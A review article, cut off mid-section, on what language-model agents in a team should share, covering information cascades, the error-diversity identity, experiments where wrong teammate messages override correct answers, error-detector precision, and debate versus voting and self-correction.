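# What language-model agents in a team should share: keeping their approaches diverse while stopping wrong hypotheses from spreading

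## What agents tell each other, and why their agreement can mislead

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. On each pass, the model reads its context, which is all the text it has to work from, and then writes an answer or calls a tool, such as a search engine or a code runner. The result goes back into the context. A team of agents, or multi-agent system, is several such programs working on one task, each with its own context. Agents can share what they find only through messages. A message is any text that one agent writes and another reads, such as a chat line, a draft or an entry in a shared file.

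According to Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both ship built-in support for agent teams, in which a lead agent starts subagents, gives each one part of the task and combines their results. Several agents can search in parallel, and one agent's discovery can save the others hours of work. But much of what agents can tell each other before a task is finished is intermediate hypotheses, meaning claims, partial results and plans that may be wrong. An agent that adopts a wrong hypothesis may also drop a better idea of its own. A team that communicates therefore has to beat both a single agent and the independent baseline, in which the same number of agents work without exchanging messages and the best or majority answer is kept.

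### Four ways of passing text

The simplest arrangement is a relay, in which one agent writes a draft and the next corrects or extends it. In the sequential systems described in *What Do Agents Communicate?* (Chun and Ahmed, 2026), each agent sees all the earlier responses. A relay takes little compute, but only the first agent approaches the problem without having seen another agent's work. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies, describes such chains as prone to error propagation.

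In a debate, agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds. Motger and colleagues found that 72.2% of debate designs connect every agent to every other and 86.1% pass messages on word for word. They attribute both choices to convention rather than systematic comparison. They warn that when agents speak in turn, early contributions can anchor later ones.

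Agents can instead write to a shared log or database that all of them read. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) calls this "shared state" and recommends it where agents build on each other's findings, since a discovery is available to everyone at once. Mistakes are shared just as quickly. The guide warns of duplicated work and of loops in which two agents keep responding to each other's entries without making progress.

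In the last arrangement, a coordinator splits the task, sends out the parts and reads the reports, so the workers don't need to see each other's text. This keeps their lines of work separate, but if one worker finds something that matters to another, the coordinator has to notice it and pass it on. Anthropic says critical details are often lost after several such handoffs. Real products mix the arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, subagents in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, normally report to the main agent, whereas members of an "agent team", a feature that is still experimental, write to each other directly and share a task list.

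### What a message can carry

Designing a team means deciding what agents send each other as well as who hears whom, and they can send very different kinds of information. For example, an agent trying to find out why an online shop's checkout keeps failing could send its colleagues an answer (the payment library is out of date), the full reasoning behind that answer, a confidence score (80% sure), a fact (the first error appeared on Tuesday) or a failed attempt (updating the library changed nothing).

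An agent that receives only another agent's answer can do little except adopt it or ignore it. If it also receives the full reasoning, it can check the steps, though following them can also lead it to the same mistake. Chun and Ahmed sort the content of agents' responses into answers, reasoning, verification, references to another agent's work, and statements that an answer remains unchanged. A statement of this last kind adds less to the original answer than it seems to, because the agent has not necessarily checked its answer again.

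A score is either an agent's own confidence or the result of a verifier, a procedure that scores or checks a claim, such as a test, a program or a separate model with tools. A verifier can add evidence that the agent did not have. An agent's confidence mostly restates evidence it already had, and is easy to combine incorrectly. Suppose two agents start at even odds, read the same document and each become 80% sure. If the team multiplies their odds as if they had read different documents, 4 to 1 times 4 to 1, it becomes 94% sure without any new evidence to justify the increase.

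Sometimes an agent's confidence score gives its teammates no information. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, imagine one agent that knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If the two types are equally likely and the order and delivery are independent, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. The agents can find out whether the connectors match by exchanging the types, but they learn nothing from exchanging the probabilities. Probabilities are enough in other cases, such as when several sensors give independent noisy readings of one machine's state, as long as someone corrects for information the agents share. Whether a summary is good enough depends on how the pieces of evidence combine to answer the question, which the sender may not know.

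The sender also doesn't always know which fact the reader needs, so letting the reader ask first can greatly reduce how much agents have to share. Chu and Shen give the example of one agent that holds a manual of yes-or-no entries and another that holds the error code to look up. With 64 entries, sending the code takes six bits and the reply takes one more. If the agent with the manual has to write first, without knowing the code, its message must be on the order of the length of the whole manual to be reliable.

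Failed attempts are perhaps the most underrated thing for agents to share, since a report of one can save every other agent from repeating it. An agent whose fix failed knows that "this fix did not work when I tried it", but "this kind of fix does not work" is only a hypothesis. A team that treats the hypothesis as fact may abandon a good approach because of one agent's typing error.

### Why disagreement has value

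Suppose that a team has to estimate a number and reports the average of its members' estimates. Krogh and Vedelsby showed in the mid-1990s that the squared error of such an average obeys an exact identity, which *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) sets out in this form:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − diversity

Diversity is the mean squared difference between the members' estimates and their average. The identity follows from writing each member's error as its estimate's difference from the average plus the average's difference from the truth, then squaring the sum and taking the mean over all members. The cross term drops out because differences from an average add up to zero. Since diversity cannot be negative, the average's squared error is never larger than the members' mean squared error, and it is smaller by exactly the diversity.

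Suppose the true value is 100 and two agents estimate 90 and 120. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, with a mean of 250. Their average is 105, and each estimate lies 15 away from it, so diversity is 225. The identity gives 250 − 225 = 25, which is the squared error of 105. If the first agent instead reads the second's message and copies it, both estimate 120, diversity falls to zero, and the squared error of their average rises to 400.

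It is tempting to blame this on copying the wrong colleague. But let the second agent copy the first instead, so that both say 90. The members' mean squared error falls from 250 to 100, so on average they have improved. The error of the team's answer has gone up all the same, from 25 to 100. **Messages can make the members better and the team worse.**

But a team benefits from competent members whose errors differ, not from disagreement in itself. Estimates of 110 and 120 also have a mean squared error of 250, but both err on the same side, so diversity is only 25 and the average has a squared error of 225. An agent that adds random noise to its estimate raises diversity, but it raises the members' error even more.

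This form of the identity covers averages and squared error. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood et al., 2023) extends it to other measures of error, each with its own way of combining the members' outputs, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) relies on that extension for probability forecasts. Many agent tasks produce outputs that can't be averaged, such as computer programs, so the team has to pick one. Diversity can then raise the chance that the majority is right, or that at least one agent is. For example, if three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.7 and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time and at least one agent is right 97.3% of the time. The second figure is useful if a verifier can tell which agent is right. If two of the agents copy the third, both figures are 70%.

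### How agreement forms without evidence

Economists have known since the early 1990s that perfectly rational people can end up in an information cascade, where each person follows earlier choices and ignores their own evidence. *Social Learning of Ranking* (Haddadan and Gao, 2026) uses a version simple enough to work through by hand. A question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. Each agent receives a private signal that is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The agents choose in turn, seeing the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Each picks the answer that is more probable given those choices and its own signal, and follows its own signal if the two answers are equally probable.

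The first agent reports its signal. The second does too, because if its signal contradicts the first agent's choice, the evidence is balanced and the tie rule applies. If the first two chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first. If they agreed, the third sees two signals for one answer and holds at most one against it, so it chooses that answer whatever its own signal was. The fourth agent can work out that the third's choice carried no information, so it faces the same two signals and chooses the same answer, as does every agent after it.

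Two wrong signals in a row have probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and two right ones have probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In the remaining 42% of cases, the two signals disagree and the process starts over. The cascade that eventually forms is therefore wrong with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5%. Under a different tie rule, in which an agent with evenly balanced evidence tosses a coin, the probability would be about 25%.

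If fifteen agents answer without seeing each other and then vote, the majority is wrong about 5% of the time. The agents in the queue have just as many signals, but on average only about three and a half of those signals influence the record, and a longer queue would not help.

The record also makes the answer look far better supported than it is, because someone who reads only the list of answers cannot tell whether the agents answered independently. If fifteen independent agents gave the same answer, the odds in its favour would be roughly 330,000 to 1. When fifteen agents in the queue give the same answer, the odds are only 5.4 to 1, because all fifteen answers rest on the first two signals.

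The cascade depends on agents seeing each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. Haddadan and Gao point out that an agent that could see the earlier private signals would do best to follow the majority of them, and its chance of error would shrink exponentially as the signals accumulated. Agents can therefore avoid a cascade either by keeping their choices to themselves or by sharing their evidence.

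The 5% figure is too low for language models because it assumes independent errors. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) argues that agents running on the same model in similar contexts tend to act alike, so if one makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. In the extreme case, where all fifteen agents receive the same signal, the vote is wrong 30% of the time, even if they exchange no messages.

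### Human groups and the trade-off

Human groups face the same problem, and they sometimes do better with less communication, especially on complex tasks. Stafford, in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, describes a 2018 experiment by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer in which groups of three looked for the shortest route through a set of points, with 17 attempts of 50 seconds each. At least one member found the best route in 44.1% of trials when members could not see each other's solutions, against 33.3% when they saw them after every round. The isolated groups had a worse average, however, because a member who found a good route could not pass it on. Groups whose members saw each other's solutions only every third round did well on both measures. This experiment used one kind of puzzle, with answers that are easy to compare. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024), in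 *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, favour delaying consensus but report mixed support from experiments. Discussion does have benefits. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, analysed 500 human group chats about a logic puzzle and found that talking raised the members' average score in 63.8% of groups. In 47.8%, however, that average still ended below the best score any member had started with.

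*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between integrating context and keeping diversity. A single agent holds everything in one memory, while parallel agents explore more widely but have to compress what they know into messages. Agents need to communicate when each holds only some of the facts needed, but constant sharing risks homogenisation, the loss of diversity that follows when agents read each other's work. The identity implies that a message helps a team that averages its estimates only if it reduces the members' mean error by more than it reduces their diversity. Selective communication, meaning any rule that decides which messages go to whom, in what form and when, aims to reduce that error without losing too much diversity. Nine experiments and systems from 2025 and 2026 test this. Five show what goes wrong when agents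 share too much or too little, and four try out ways to communicate selectively.

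## One wrong message to an agent that could answer correctly alone

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the smallest possible team, with two agents and one message. In this draft-and-review handoff, one agent, the sender, writes a draft answer with its reasoning. The other, the receiver, reads the draft and gives the final answer. The receiver can also have its own evidence, such as passages that contain the answer, so the experiment can show what happens when the sender's message conflicts with that evidence.

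The 750 items come from five benchmarks. BIRD tests writing database queries, HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA contain questions that require facts from several passages, and DROP tests reading comprehension. In the main experiment the sender was always gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The receivers were gpt-4o-mini itself, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. As of December 2026, gpt-4o-mini is several generations behind current models, and the other four, though newer, are also behind the best ones. The sender's error rate ranged from 13% on 2WikiMultihopQA to 61% on BIRD, so it was risky for a receiver to accept its messages unchecked.

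### What a message is worth

Each receiver answered each item in four conditions: with and without the evidence, and with the message either shown or replaced by a neutral placeholder. Gong and colleagues define two quantities:

message value = accuracy with the message shown − accuracy with the message hidden

evidence-message interaction = message value without evidence − message value with evidence

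When gpt-4o-mini answered HotpotQA questions without evidence, the messages raised its accuracy by 34.3 points, from 33.1% to 67.4%. With evidence, the same messages lowered its accuracy by 5.7 points, from 72.9% to 67.2%. The difference between these two effects, the interaction, is 40 points. It was positive in all 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark.

A positive interaction proves little by itself. If the evidence already contains the answer, a message that repeats it adds nothing, and its value falls towards zero. But it should not fall below zero. A receiver that can freely ignore a message can always give the answer it would have given without it, so if it makes the best use of what it reads, its average accuracy cannot go down. A negative value means that the receiver follows messages it would do better to ignore. (This holds for averages, not for single items. Even an ideal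 receiver will sometimes abandon a right answer because a usually reliable sender is wrong.)

With evidence available, message value averaged −0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. That average hides large differences. Leaving out DROP, message value was significantly negative in 13 of the 20 remaining combinations and significantly positive in four. Adding up the counts for each receiver over those four benchmarks shows who gained and who lost:

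| Receiver | Right without the message | Of these, wrong with it | Wrong without the message | Of these, right with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 361 | 43 | 269 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 388 | 50 | 242 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 455 | 76 | 175 | 27 |
| GLM-5 | 483 | 54 | 147 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 497 | 51 | 133 | 17 |

The two weakest receivers gained more correct answers than they lost, while the three strongest lost more than they gained. All five read drafts by gpt-4o-mini, so the stronger receivers had more correct answers to lose and fewer errors that the drafts could fix. Gong and colleagues also tried other senders, and the more accurate ones caused fewer overrides but still caused some.

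### Receivers copy the sender's mistake

In this experiment, an override occurs when a receiver that could answer an item alone gets it wrong after reading the message. A receiver could answer an item alone if it was right in at least two of three runs with the evidence and no message. Across the five receivers and five benchmarks, 2,667 cases met this criterion, and 297 of them (11.1%) ended in an override. The rate was highest for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD, at 24 of 75 cases (32%).

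These rates understate the danger of a wrong message, because the 2,667 cases include many in which the sender was right. A follow-up on HotpotQA used only questions that the sender got wrong and the receiver got right when working alone. In that test, gpt-4o-mini abandoned 17 of 64 correct answers, DeepSeek 10 of 64 and Kimi 3 of 70.

Gong and colleagues audited 82 overrides and found that in 77 of them (94%) the receiver gave the sender's specific wrong answer. If conflicting text had merely confused the receiver into choosing a wrong answer at random, the two would match only about 20% of the time, even if each question had only five plausible wrong answers.

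They then tested whether the receiver's answer depends on the message's conclusion. Another language model rewrote each message to reach the opposite conclusion, correcting wrong ones and corrupting right ones, while the receiver's evidence stayed the same. The rewritten messages kept the step-by-step format and 60% to 73% of the text. In all 11 combinations tested, corrupting a right conclusion lowered accuracy and correcting a wrong one raised it. On HotpotQA items where the sender had been right, accuracy was 90.8% with no message, 96.0% with the original message and 57.0% with the corrupted one. Because reversing the conclusions changed accuracy, the messages must have done more than repeat the evidence.

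A much smaller edit, which changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating the conclusion, also had an effect. On LBMusique it flipped 12 of 48 right answers from gpt-4o-mini and 13 of 51 from DeepSeek, but only 3 of 49 from Kimi. A receiver that followed the reasoning closely would have noticed that the unchanged steps no longer led to the stated answer. On BIRD, where the answer is a database query, the edit flipped just 1 of 113.

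Four other explanations could account for the overrides, and Gong and colleagues ran a control for each:

- **Deference to a teammate.** They presented the same wrong message as a teammate's draft, as the output of an unverified tool, or with no source at all. On HotpotQA, gpt-4o-mini gave up 17, 16 and 18 of its 64 right answers respectively, against 1 when the message was hidden. Telling it that the evidence takes precedence over the draft still left 16 overrides.
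- **Order of reading.** The message might anchor the receiver simply because it comes first. But receivers that answered from the evidence before seeing the message still switched to the sender's wrong answer afterwards.
- **A second attempt.** Any model asked to look again may change its mind. In a matched test, the receiver went through the same two-step review with either the message or a placeholder. Among HotpotQA items where the sender was wrong, 47 were right only without the message and 5 were right only with it, counting three receivers together.
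- **Scoring.** A message might change the format of an answer so that a right answer looks wrong. More lenient scoring of yes-or-no answers reduced the override rate but did not bring it to zero. In the teammate version of the label test, 45 of 51 overrides matched the sender's wrong answer exactly, and none was a yes-or-no answer.

The label test makes social deference an unlikely cause when there is one sender, but deference may play a role when several peers agree. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) found that unanimous wrong peers mislead models more than unanimous right ones correct them.

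### Seeing the evidence and following the message anyway

Having the receiver reason step by step before it answers worked well against errors that the researchers had planted. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek's override rate fell from 45% to 9% and Kimi's from 15% to 1%. Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly help any of the four models tested against mistakes that senders had made themselves, and the rate for gpt-5.4, an OpenAI model that predates the GPT-6 series, rose from 15% to 32%. On LBMusique, Kimi's rate fell from 91% to 45% on the 11 items that allow a direct comparison, but it still abandoned nearly half of its right answers. Natural mistakes may be harder to resist because they come with the plausible reasoning that produced them.

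The test gives little evidence about how gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.4 reasoned, because they wrote no substantive reasoning in 76% and 87% of their override cases, even though the prompt asked for it. DeepSeek and Kimi always wrote some, and in nearly all of their 60 cases they cited the relevant evidence and then gave the sender's answer. One question asked which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the US. DeepSeek wrote that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, and that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", but then answered Wang "for consistency".

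Agents on longer tasks make similar mistakes. In 68 of the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines, evidence against the error was on record before the error's effects showed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of these runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but did not change course. Putting the right evidence in an agent's context is therefore not enough to ensure that it corrects an error. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it does not show how often agents catch such errors in time.

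### How good must an error detector be?

If receivers cannot reliably ignore wrong messages, a system could remove those messages before the receivers see them. Gong and colleagues tested the effect of removing messages with gpt-4o-mini as the receiver. When the sender was wrong, removal raised accuracy by 10.9 points on BIRD, 6.7 on LBMusique and 1.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. When the sender was right, removal lowered accuracy by 20.7 points on BIRD and 25.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

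In these tests, the researchers used the correct answers to identify wrong drafts, so the gains are an upper bound on what removing wrong messages can do with this receiver. A working system would need a verifier to detect messages that are likely to be wrong, and it would sometimes flag a correct one.

Let p be the detector's precision, meaning the share of flagged messages that really are wrong. Let G be the average gain from removing a wrong message and L the average loss from removing a right one. The average change in accuracy per flagged message is then

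p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when p is greater than L / (L + G), the break-even precision. The break-even is 20.7 / (20.7 + 10.9), or 66%, on BIRD and 25.4 / (25.4 + 1.7), or 94%, on 2WikiMultihopQA, and both match the paper's figures. Gong and colleagues give no break-even for LBMusique, but their overall averages imply a loss of about 18.9 points, which puts the break-even at 74%. The rule assumes that the wrong and right messages a detector flags are typical of wrong and right messages in general. It also leaves out the detector's recall, the share of wrong messages it catches, which affects how much a team gains but not whether it gains.

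The paper's appendix also reports a trial with a real detector, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model well behind Gemini 4. The detector read each message alongside the receiver's evidence and judged whether the message's conclusion was likely to be wrong.

| | BIRD | LBMusique | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a wrong answer | 61% | 44% | 13% |
| Break-even precision | 66% | 74% | 94% |
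| Detector's precision | 92% | 81% | 35% |
| Accuracy with every message kept | 40.0% | 53.9% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy with flagged messages removed | 46.0% | 55.3% | 73.0% |

Accuracy rose on the two benchmarks where precision was above break-even and fell on the one where it was below. The changes were small, and simply rerunning the same receiver on the flagged items reached 44.7% on BIRD and 55.3% on LBMusique, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with removing the message.

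The detector has poor precision on 2WikiMultihopQA mostly because the sender is usually right. It flagged 13 of 104 correct messages there and 5 of 58 on BIRD, which are fairly similar rates. But BIRD had 92 wrong messages, while 2WikiMultihopQA had 16, of which the detector caught 7. To reach 94% precision while catching those 7, it would have to raise fewer than one false alarm per 200 correct messages. Removing messages is harder to justify when the sender is more often right, so teams built from current models, which make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, would need a far more precise detector than this one.

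Giving the flagged items to a different model, again without the message, worked better than just removing the message, reaching 49.3% on BIRD and 61.4% on LBMusique. Most of that advantage comes from the replacement model's skill. Across eight replacement models on BIRD, accuracy when working alone explained 77% of the variation in how much they recovered. But gpt-4.1-mini recovered 17.4 points on the items where the sender was wrong, compared with 10.9 when gpt-4o-mini tried again without the message, even though the two are about equally accurate alone. This may be because a model shares fewer blind spots with another model than with a copy of itself, though other differences between the two could also explain it.

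### Wrong messages that help

The break-even rule assumes that removing a wrong message helps on average, which is not always true. When Kimi K2.6 was the sender on LBMusique, 87 of its drafts had wrong answers, and showing those drafts to the receiver raised accuracy by 10.5 points. Accuracy fell by 22.8 points on the 18 items that the receiver could solve alone and rose by 19.1 points on the 69 that it could not. Using a perfect detector of wrong answers to remove these drafts would therefore have lowered the team's accuracy. In 86% of the cases where a wrong draft helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning.

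*Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. Five agents each proposed a solution, another agent combined them, and the researchers reran the combining agent with each message removed in turn. With Google's Gemma 4 31B, they found 73 messages that had wrong answers but seemed to help, and 34 of these helped again in fresh runs. They had expected at most 11 to 21 to do so by chance.

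In one materials science problem, an agent combined five messages that all gave wrong answers. One message contained a formula that gives the correct answer, 7.00 mm, but stated its answer as 1.73 mm. The agent was right in 13 of 40 runs with all five messages, in none of 20 without that message, and in 19 of 20 when the researchers instead removed a different one. Checking the answers would have ruled out both messages, though only the first was worth keeping. Yang and colleagues found much weaker evidence of useful wrong messages with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and none of the selection methods they tested reliably identified such messages in advance.

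Sometimes a wrong message is useful only alongside another wrong message. In an arithmetic problem from *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026), one agent forgot to subtract the bees that had already returned to a hive, and another left out the later departures. A third agent got the right answer when it read both messages but failed when it read either one alone. This single worked example shows only that such cases exist.

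A system can also decide whether to pass on a message without judging the message. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, measure the receiver's confidence before it reads anything and skip the message if that confidence is above a threshold. They set the threshold with a statistical test so that, with high probability, skipping changes no more than 5% of the answers concerned. With Llama 3.1 8B as the receiver on science exam questions, the system skipped 68% of messages and kept 3.24 of the 3.41 points that messages had added. But the test checks only whether reading the message would have changed the receiver's answer, not whether either answer is right. A system tuned this way mostly skips messages that would have changed nothing, so it saves time but doesn't stop many messages from overriding the receiver's answer. The models in the study are also small and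 generations old.

### Changing what the message contains

A team can change what messages contain instead of removing whole messages. Chun and Ahmed, whose five kinds of message content were described earlier, ran five designs of three-agent teams on 4,133 maths, question-answering and code problems. They then deleted one kind of content at a time from the agents' messages. Deleting stated answers raised maths accuracy by 6.5 points with one model and 8.4 with the other, averaged over the five designs. This fits the evidence from overrides, because a stated answer is the easiest part of a message to copy.

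The effect of deleting reasoning depended on the team. It lowered maths scores by 16 and 19 points in a relay of a planner, a solver and a reviewer, but raised them by 15 and 18 in a relay of identical agents. Some of the other results are hard to believe. In one relay, statements that an answer remained unchanged appeared in under 1% of responses to code problems, yet deleting them reportedly raised accuracy from 34.9% to 100%. That cannot be true of the full set of problems, so the figure may cover only the few where such statements occurred.

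Chun and Ahmed used these tests to design a recovery method called CARA, short for Category-Aware Recovery Augmentation. Each agent's prompt requires it to write out its reasoning and a verification of its answer. Any agent that has read earlier responses must also refer to them. A program then searches the response for the labels "Reasoning:", "Verification:" and "Reference:". If one is missing, the program sends the response back, up to three times. It does not check whether the agent verified anything.

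CARA's headline recovery rate of up to 86% comes from failures that the researchers caused by deleting content. Across all their counts, CARA fixed 1,480 of 2,227 such failures, or 66%. It fixed 1,940 of the 16,524 failures that also occurred with nothing deleted, or 12%. The 12% is the better guide to what a working team could expect, though it may be too high, because any second attempt would probably have fixed some of those failures. The researchers applied CARA only to problems they knew the team had failed, so the results do not show how many right answers it would turn wrong. Both models were versions of Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024.

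A verification is more useful if the reader can check it. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) compared checks that quote the original source with checks that only assert the right answer. In simulations with three models, quoting the source prevented every error. Bare assertions did about as well with two of the models but clearly worse with gpt-4o-mini. In a real coding product, requiring a quotation cut errors from 15 in 40 trials to 3. Warning the agent that its files might be unreliable cut them to 1, but the difference between 3 and 1 could easily be chance.

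Quotation may help by directing the receiver to the relevant passage. The receivers in the override experiment already had all the evidence they needed but still followed the sender. When Gong and colleagues added warnings to messages they knew to be wrong, the most effective warning identified the sender's answer and the evidence contradicting it. A general warning that the message might contain errors helped less, and a warning about a made-up conflict did not help.

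## Debate among copies of one model, and limits on who hears whom

In a draft-and-review handoff, one agent reads one message. In a multi-agent debate, every agent is both a sender and a receiver. Du and colleagues introduced the standard version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2024), and Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, set out its steps:

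1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent receives the question again, together with its own answer, the other agents' responses and an instruction to use them as advice in revising its answer.
3. All agents revise at the same time, and step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The team gives the most common final answer.

The independent baseline is a team that votes immediately after step 1. Debate is often the baseline for newer systems, such as ExComm, which sends corrections only to agents whose beliefs conflict. But a system that beats debate may still do no better than a vote without debate.

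Choi and colleagues compared debate with plain voting in teams of five agents on seven benchmarks, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, small models from 2024 that are many generations behind current ones. Averaged over the benchmarks, a single Qwen agent scored 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and voting 76.9%. With Llama, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Voting's lead over debate with Qwen comes entirely from 100 arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. Without them, both average about 73%. Debate therefore beat a single agent, but voting explains the improvement.

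Debate's advantage over voting in earlier studies may be partly due to a scoring error. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers to school maths problems with the method from Du's study, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they had the agents state their final answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%.

### Why debate is neutral on average

Choi and colleagues explain these results by arguing that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale during debate. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. For example, a gambler's money in a fair game goes up and down, but the gambler cannot expect to gain by playing another round.

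Their model of an agent works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. It then reads the team's answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each. Suppose the urn holds S balls, of which a share p stands for the right answer, and the agent reads n answers that are right with average probability q. Then

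expected new share = (S × p + n × q) / (S + n)

If q equals p, the expected new share is also p. For example, if five identical agents each start with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, p is 0.6. On average, three of the five answers are right, which brings each agent to nine right balls out of 15, so the share stays at 0.6. If all five are right, the share rises to 0.73, and if only one is right, it falls to 0.47.

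The theorem concerns each agent's chance of being right, and the majority vote's chance has to be calculated separately. In this example, the majority of five independent answers is right 68.3% of the time, which falls to 67.5% after one round of debate. Each agent is as likely to be right as before, but all five have added the same five balls to their urns, so they are now more likely to be wrong together.

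The result depends on three assumptions. The agents that an agent hears must have the same average belief as it does, which is true of identical agents that all hear each other. Right and wrong answers must carry equal weight. A message must contain no information beyond its answer. Cutting links alone can break the first assumption, because agents with different neighbours come to hold different beliefs, but it moves beliefs towards wrong answers as readily as towards right ones. To do better, a filter has to make right answers count for more than wrong ones, either by delivering them more often or by giving readers a good reason to prefer them.

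Choi and colleagues tested how much such a bias could achieve. They used the answer key to prevent any Qwen agent that had answered correctly from changing its answer, and average accuracy rose as high as 83.6%. A working system has no answer key, and two rules that used the majority answer instead reached at most 76.3%, better than ordinary debate but still slightly below a plain vote.

In real debates, accuracy sometimes fell. A single Qwen agent solved 81% of the arithmetic problems, but the agents averaged 54% in the first round of debate. In later rounds, accuracy stayed roughly flat on most benchmarks, as the theory predicts, but it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic.

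### Debate against isolated self-correction

Comparing debate with an immediate vote is slightly unfair to voting, because debating agents get several attempts at each question. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave isolated agents the same number of attempts. Teams of ten copies of one model answered each question in three rounds under three conditions. In the debate condition, each agent read the answers, confidence scores and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction condition, each agent received the same kind of instruction to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In the noise condition, each agent read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. In all three conditions, the most common answer became the team's answer.

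The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, all far behind current models. GSM-Hard contains school maths problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and every other combination of model and benchmark used 100 questions.

| | Debate | Self-correction | Noise | Tokens per problem, debate | Tokens per problem, self-correction |
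|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

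Debate scored below self-correction in all six comparisons, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because every agent had to read the output of nine others. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading about the one they were solving.

On MMLU-Hard, at least one of the ten Qwen agents had the right answer 87.7% of the time after self-correction but 74.3% of the time after debate, so even a perfect verifier choosing among the final answers would have done worse after debate. Letting each Qwen agent read responses from two others instead of nine cut token use by more than half but left accuracy almost unchanged, at 59.7% on GSM-Hard and 60.7% on MMLU-Hard.

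A tight limit on answer length can make debate look much more harmful than it is. When Bertalanič and Fortuna allowed only 350 tokens per answer on MMLU-Hard, 82% of Ministral's answers in the last round of debate were cut off before stating a result, and debate trailed self-correction by 26 points. With 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3 points. The token limit does not explain Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard, where fewer than 1% of answers were unusable.

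Debate may do better with models that reason at length before they answer, as current ones do. With Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, debate scored 90% on MMLU-Hard, compared with 87% for self-correction, but 72.0% on GSM-Hard, compared with 73.6%. Each benchmark had 100 questions, so both differences could be due to chance. Greater size alone did not help, as teams of Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6% on GSM-Hard with debate and 63.0% with self-correction.

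Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested mixed teams, with five agents from each of two model families. The Qwen and Llama team scored 33.7% on GSM-Hard, compared with 58.8% for the all-Qwen debate team. Debate cannot explain the whole gap, so the result is weaker evidence against mixing models than it looks. Before the mixed team exchanged any messages, at least one of its agents was right on only 19.3% of problems, compared with 39.7% for ten Qwen agents and 45.3% for ten Llama agents. A team with five of each should score much closer to those figures, so the problems or settings probably differed.

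The exception was the mixed team of Llama and Ministral, which scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard with debate. All-Llama and all-Ministral debate teams scored 39.3% and 20.7%, and the mixed team scored 50.0% when its agents worked in isolation. But on MMLU-Hard, the mixed team did worse with debate (48.0%) than in isolation (54.5%). Optimisation tasks, where models from different families exchange complete solutions, are a separate case.

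### Which changes do messages cause?

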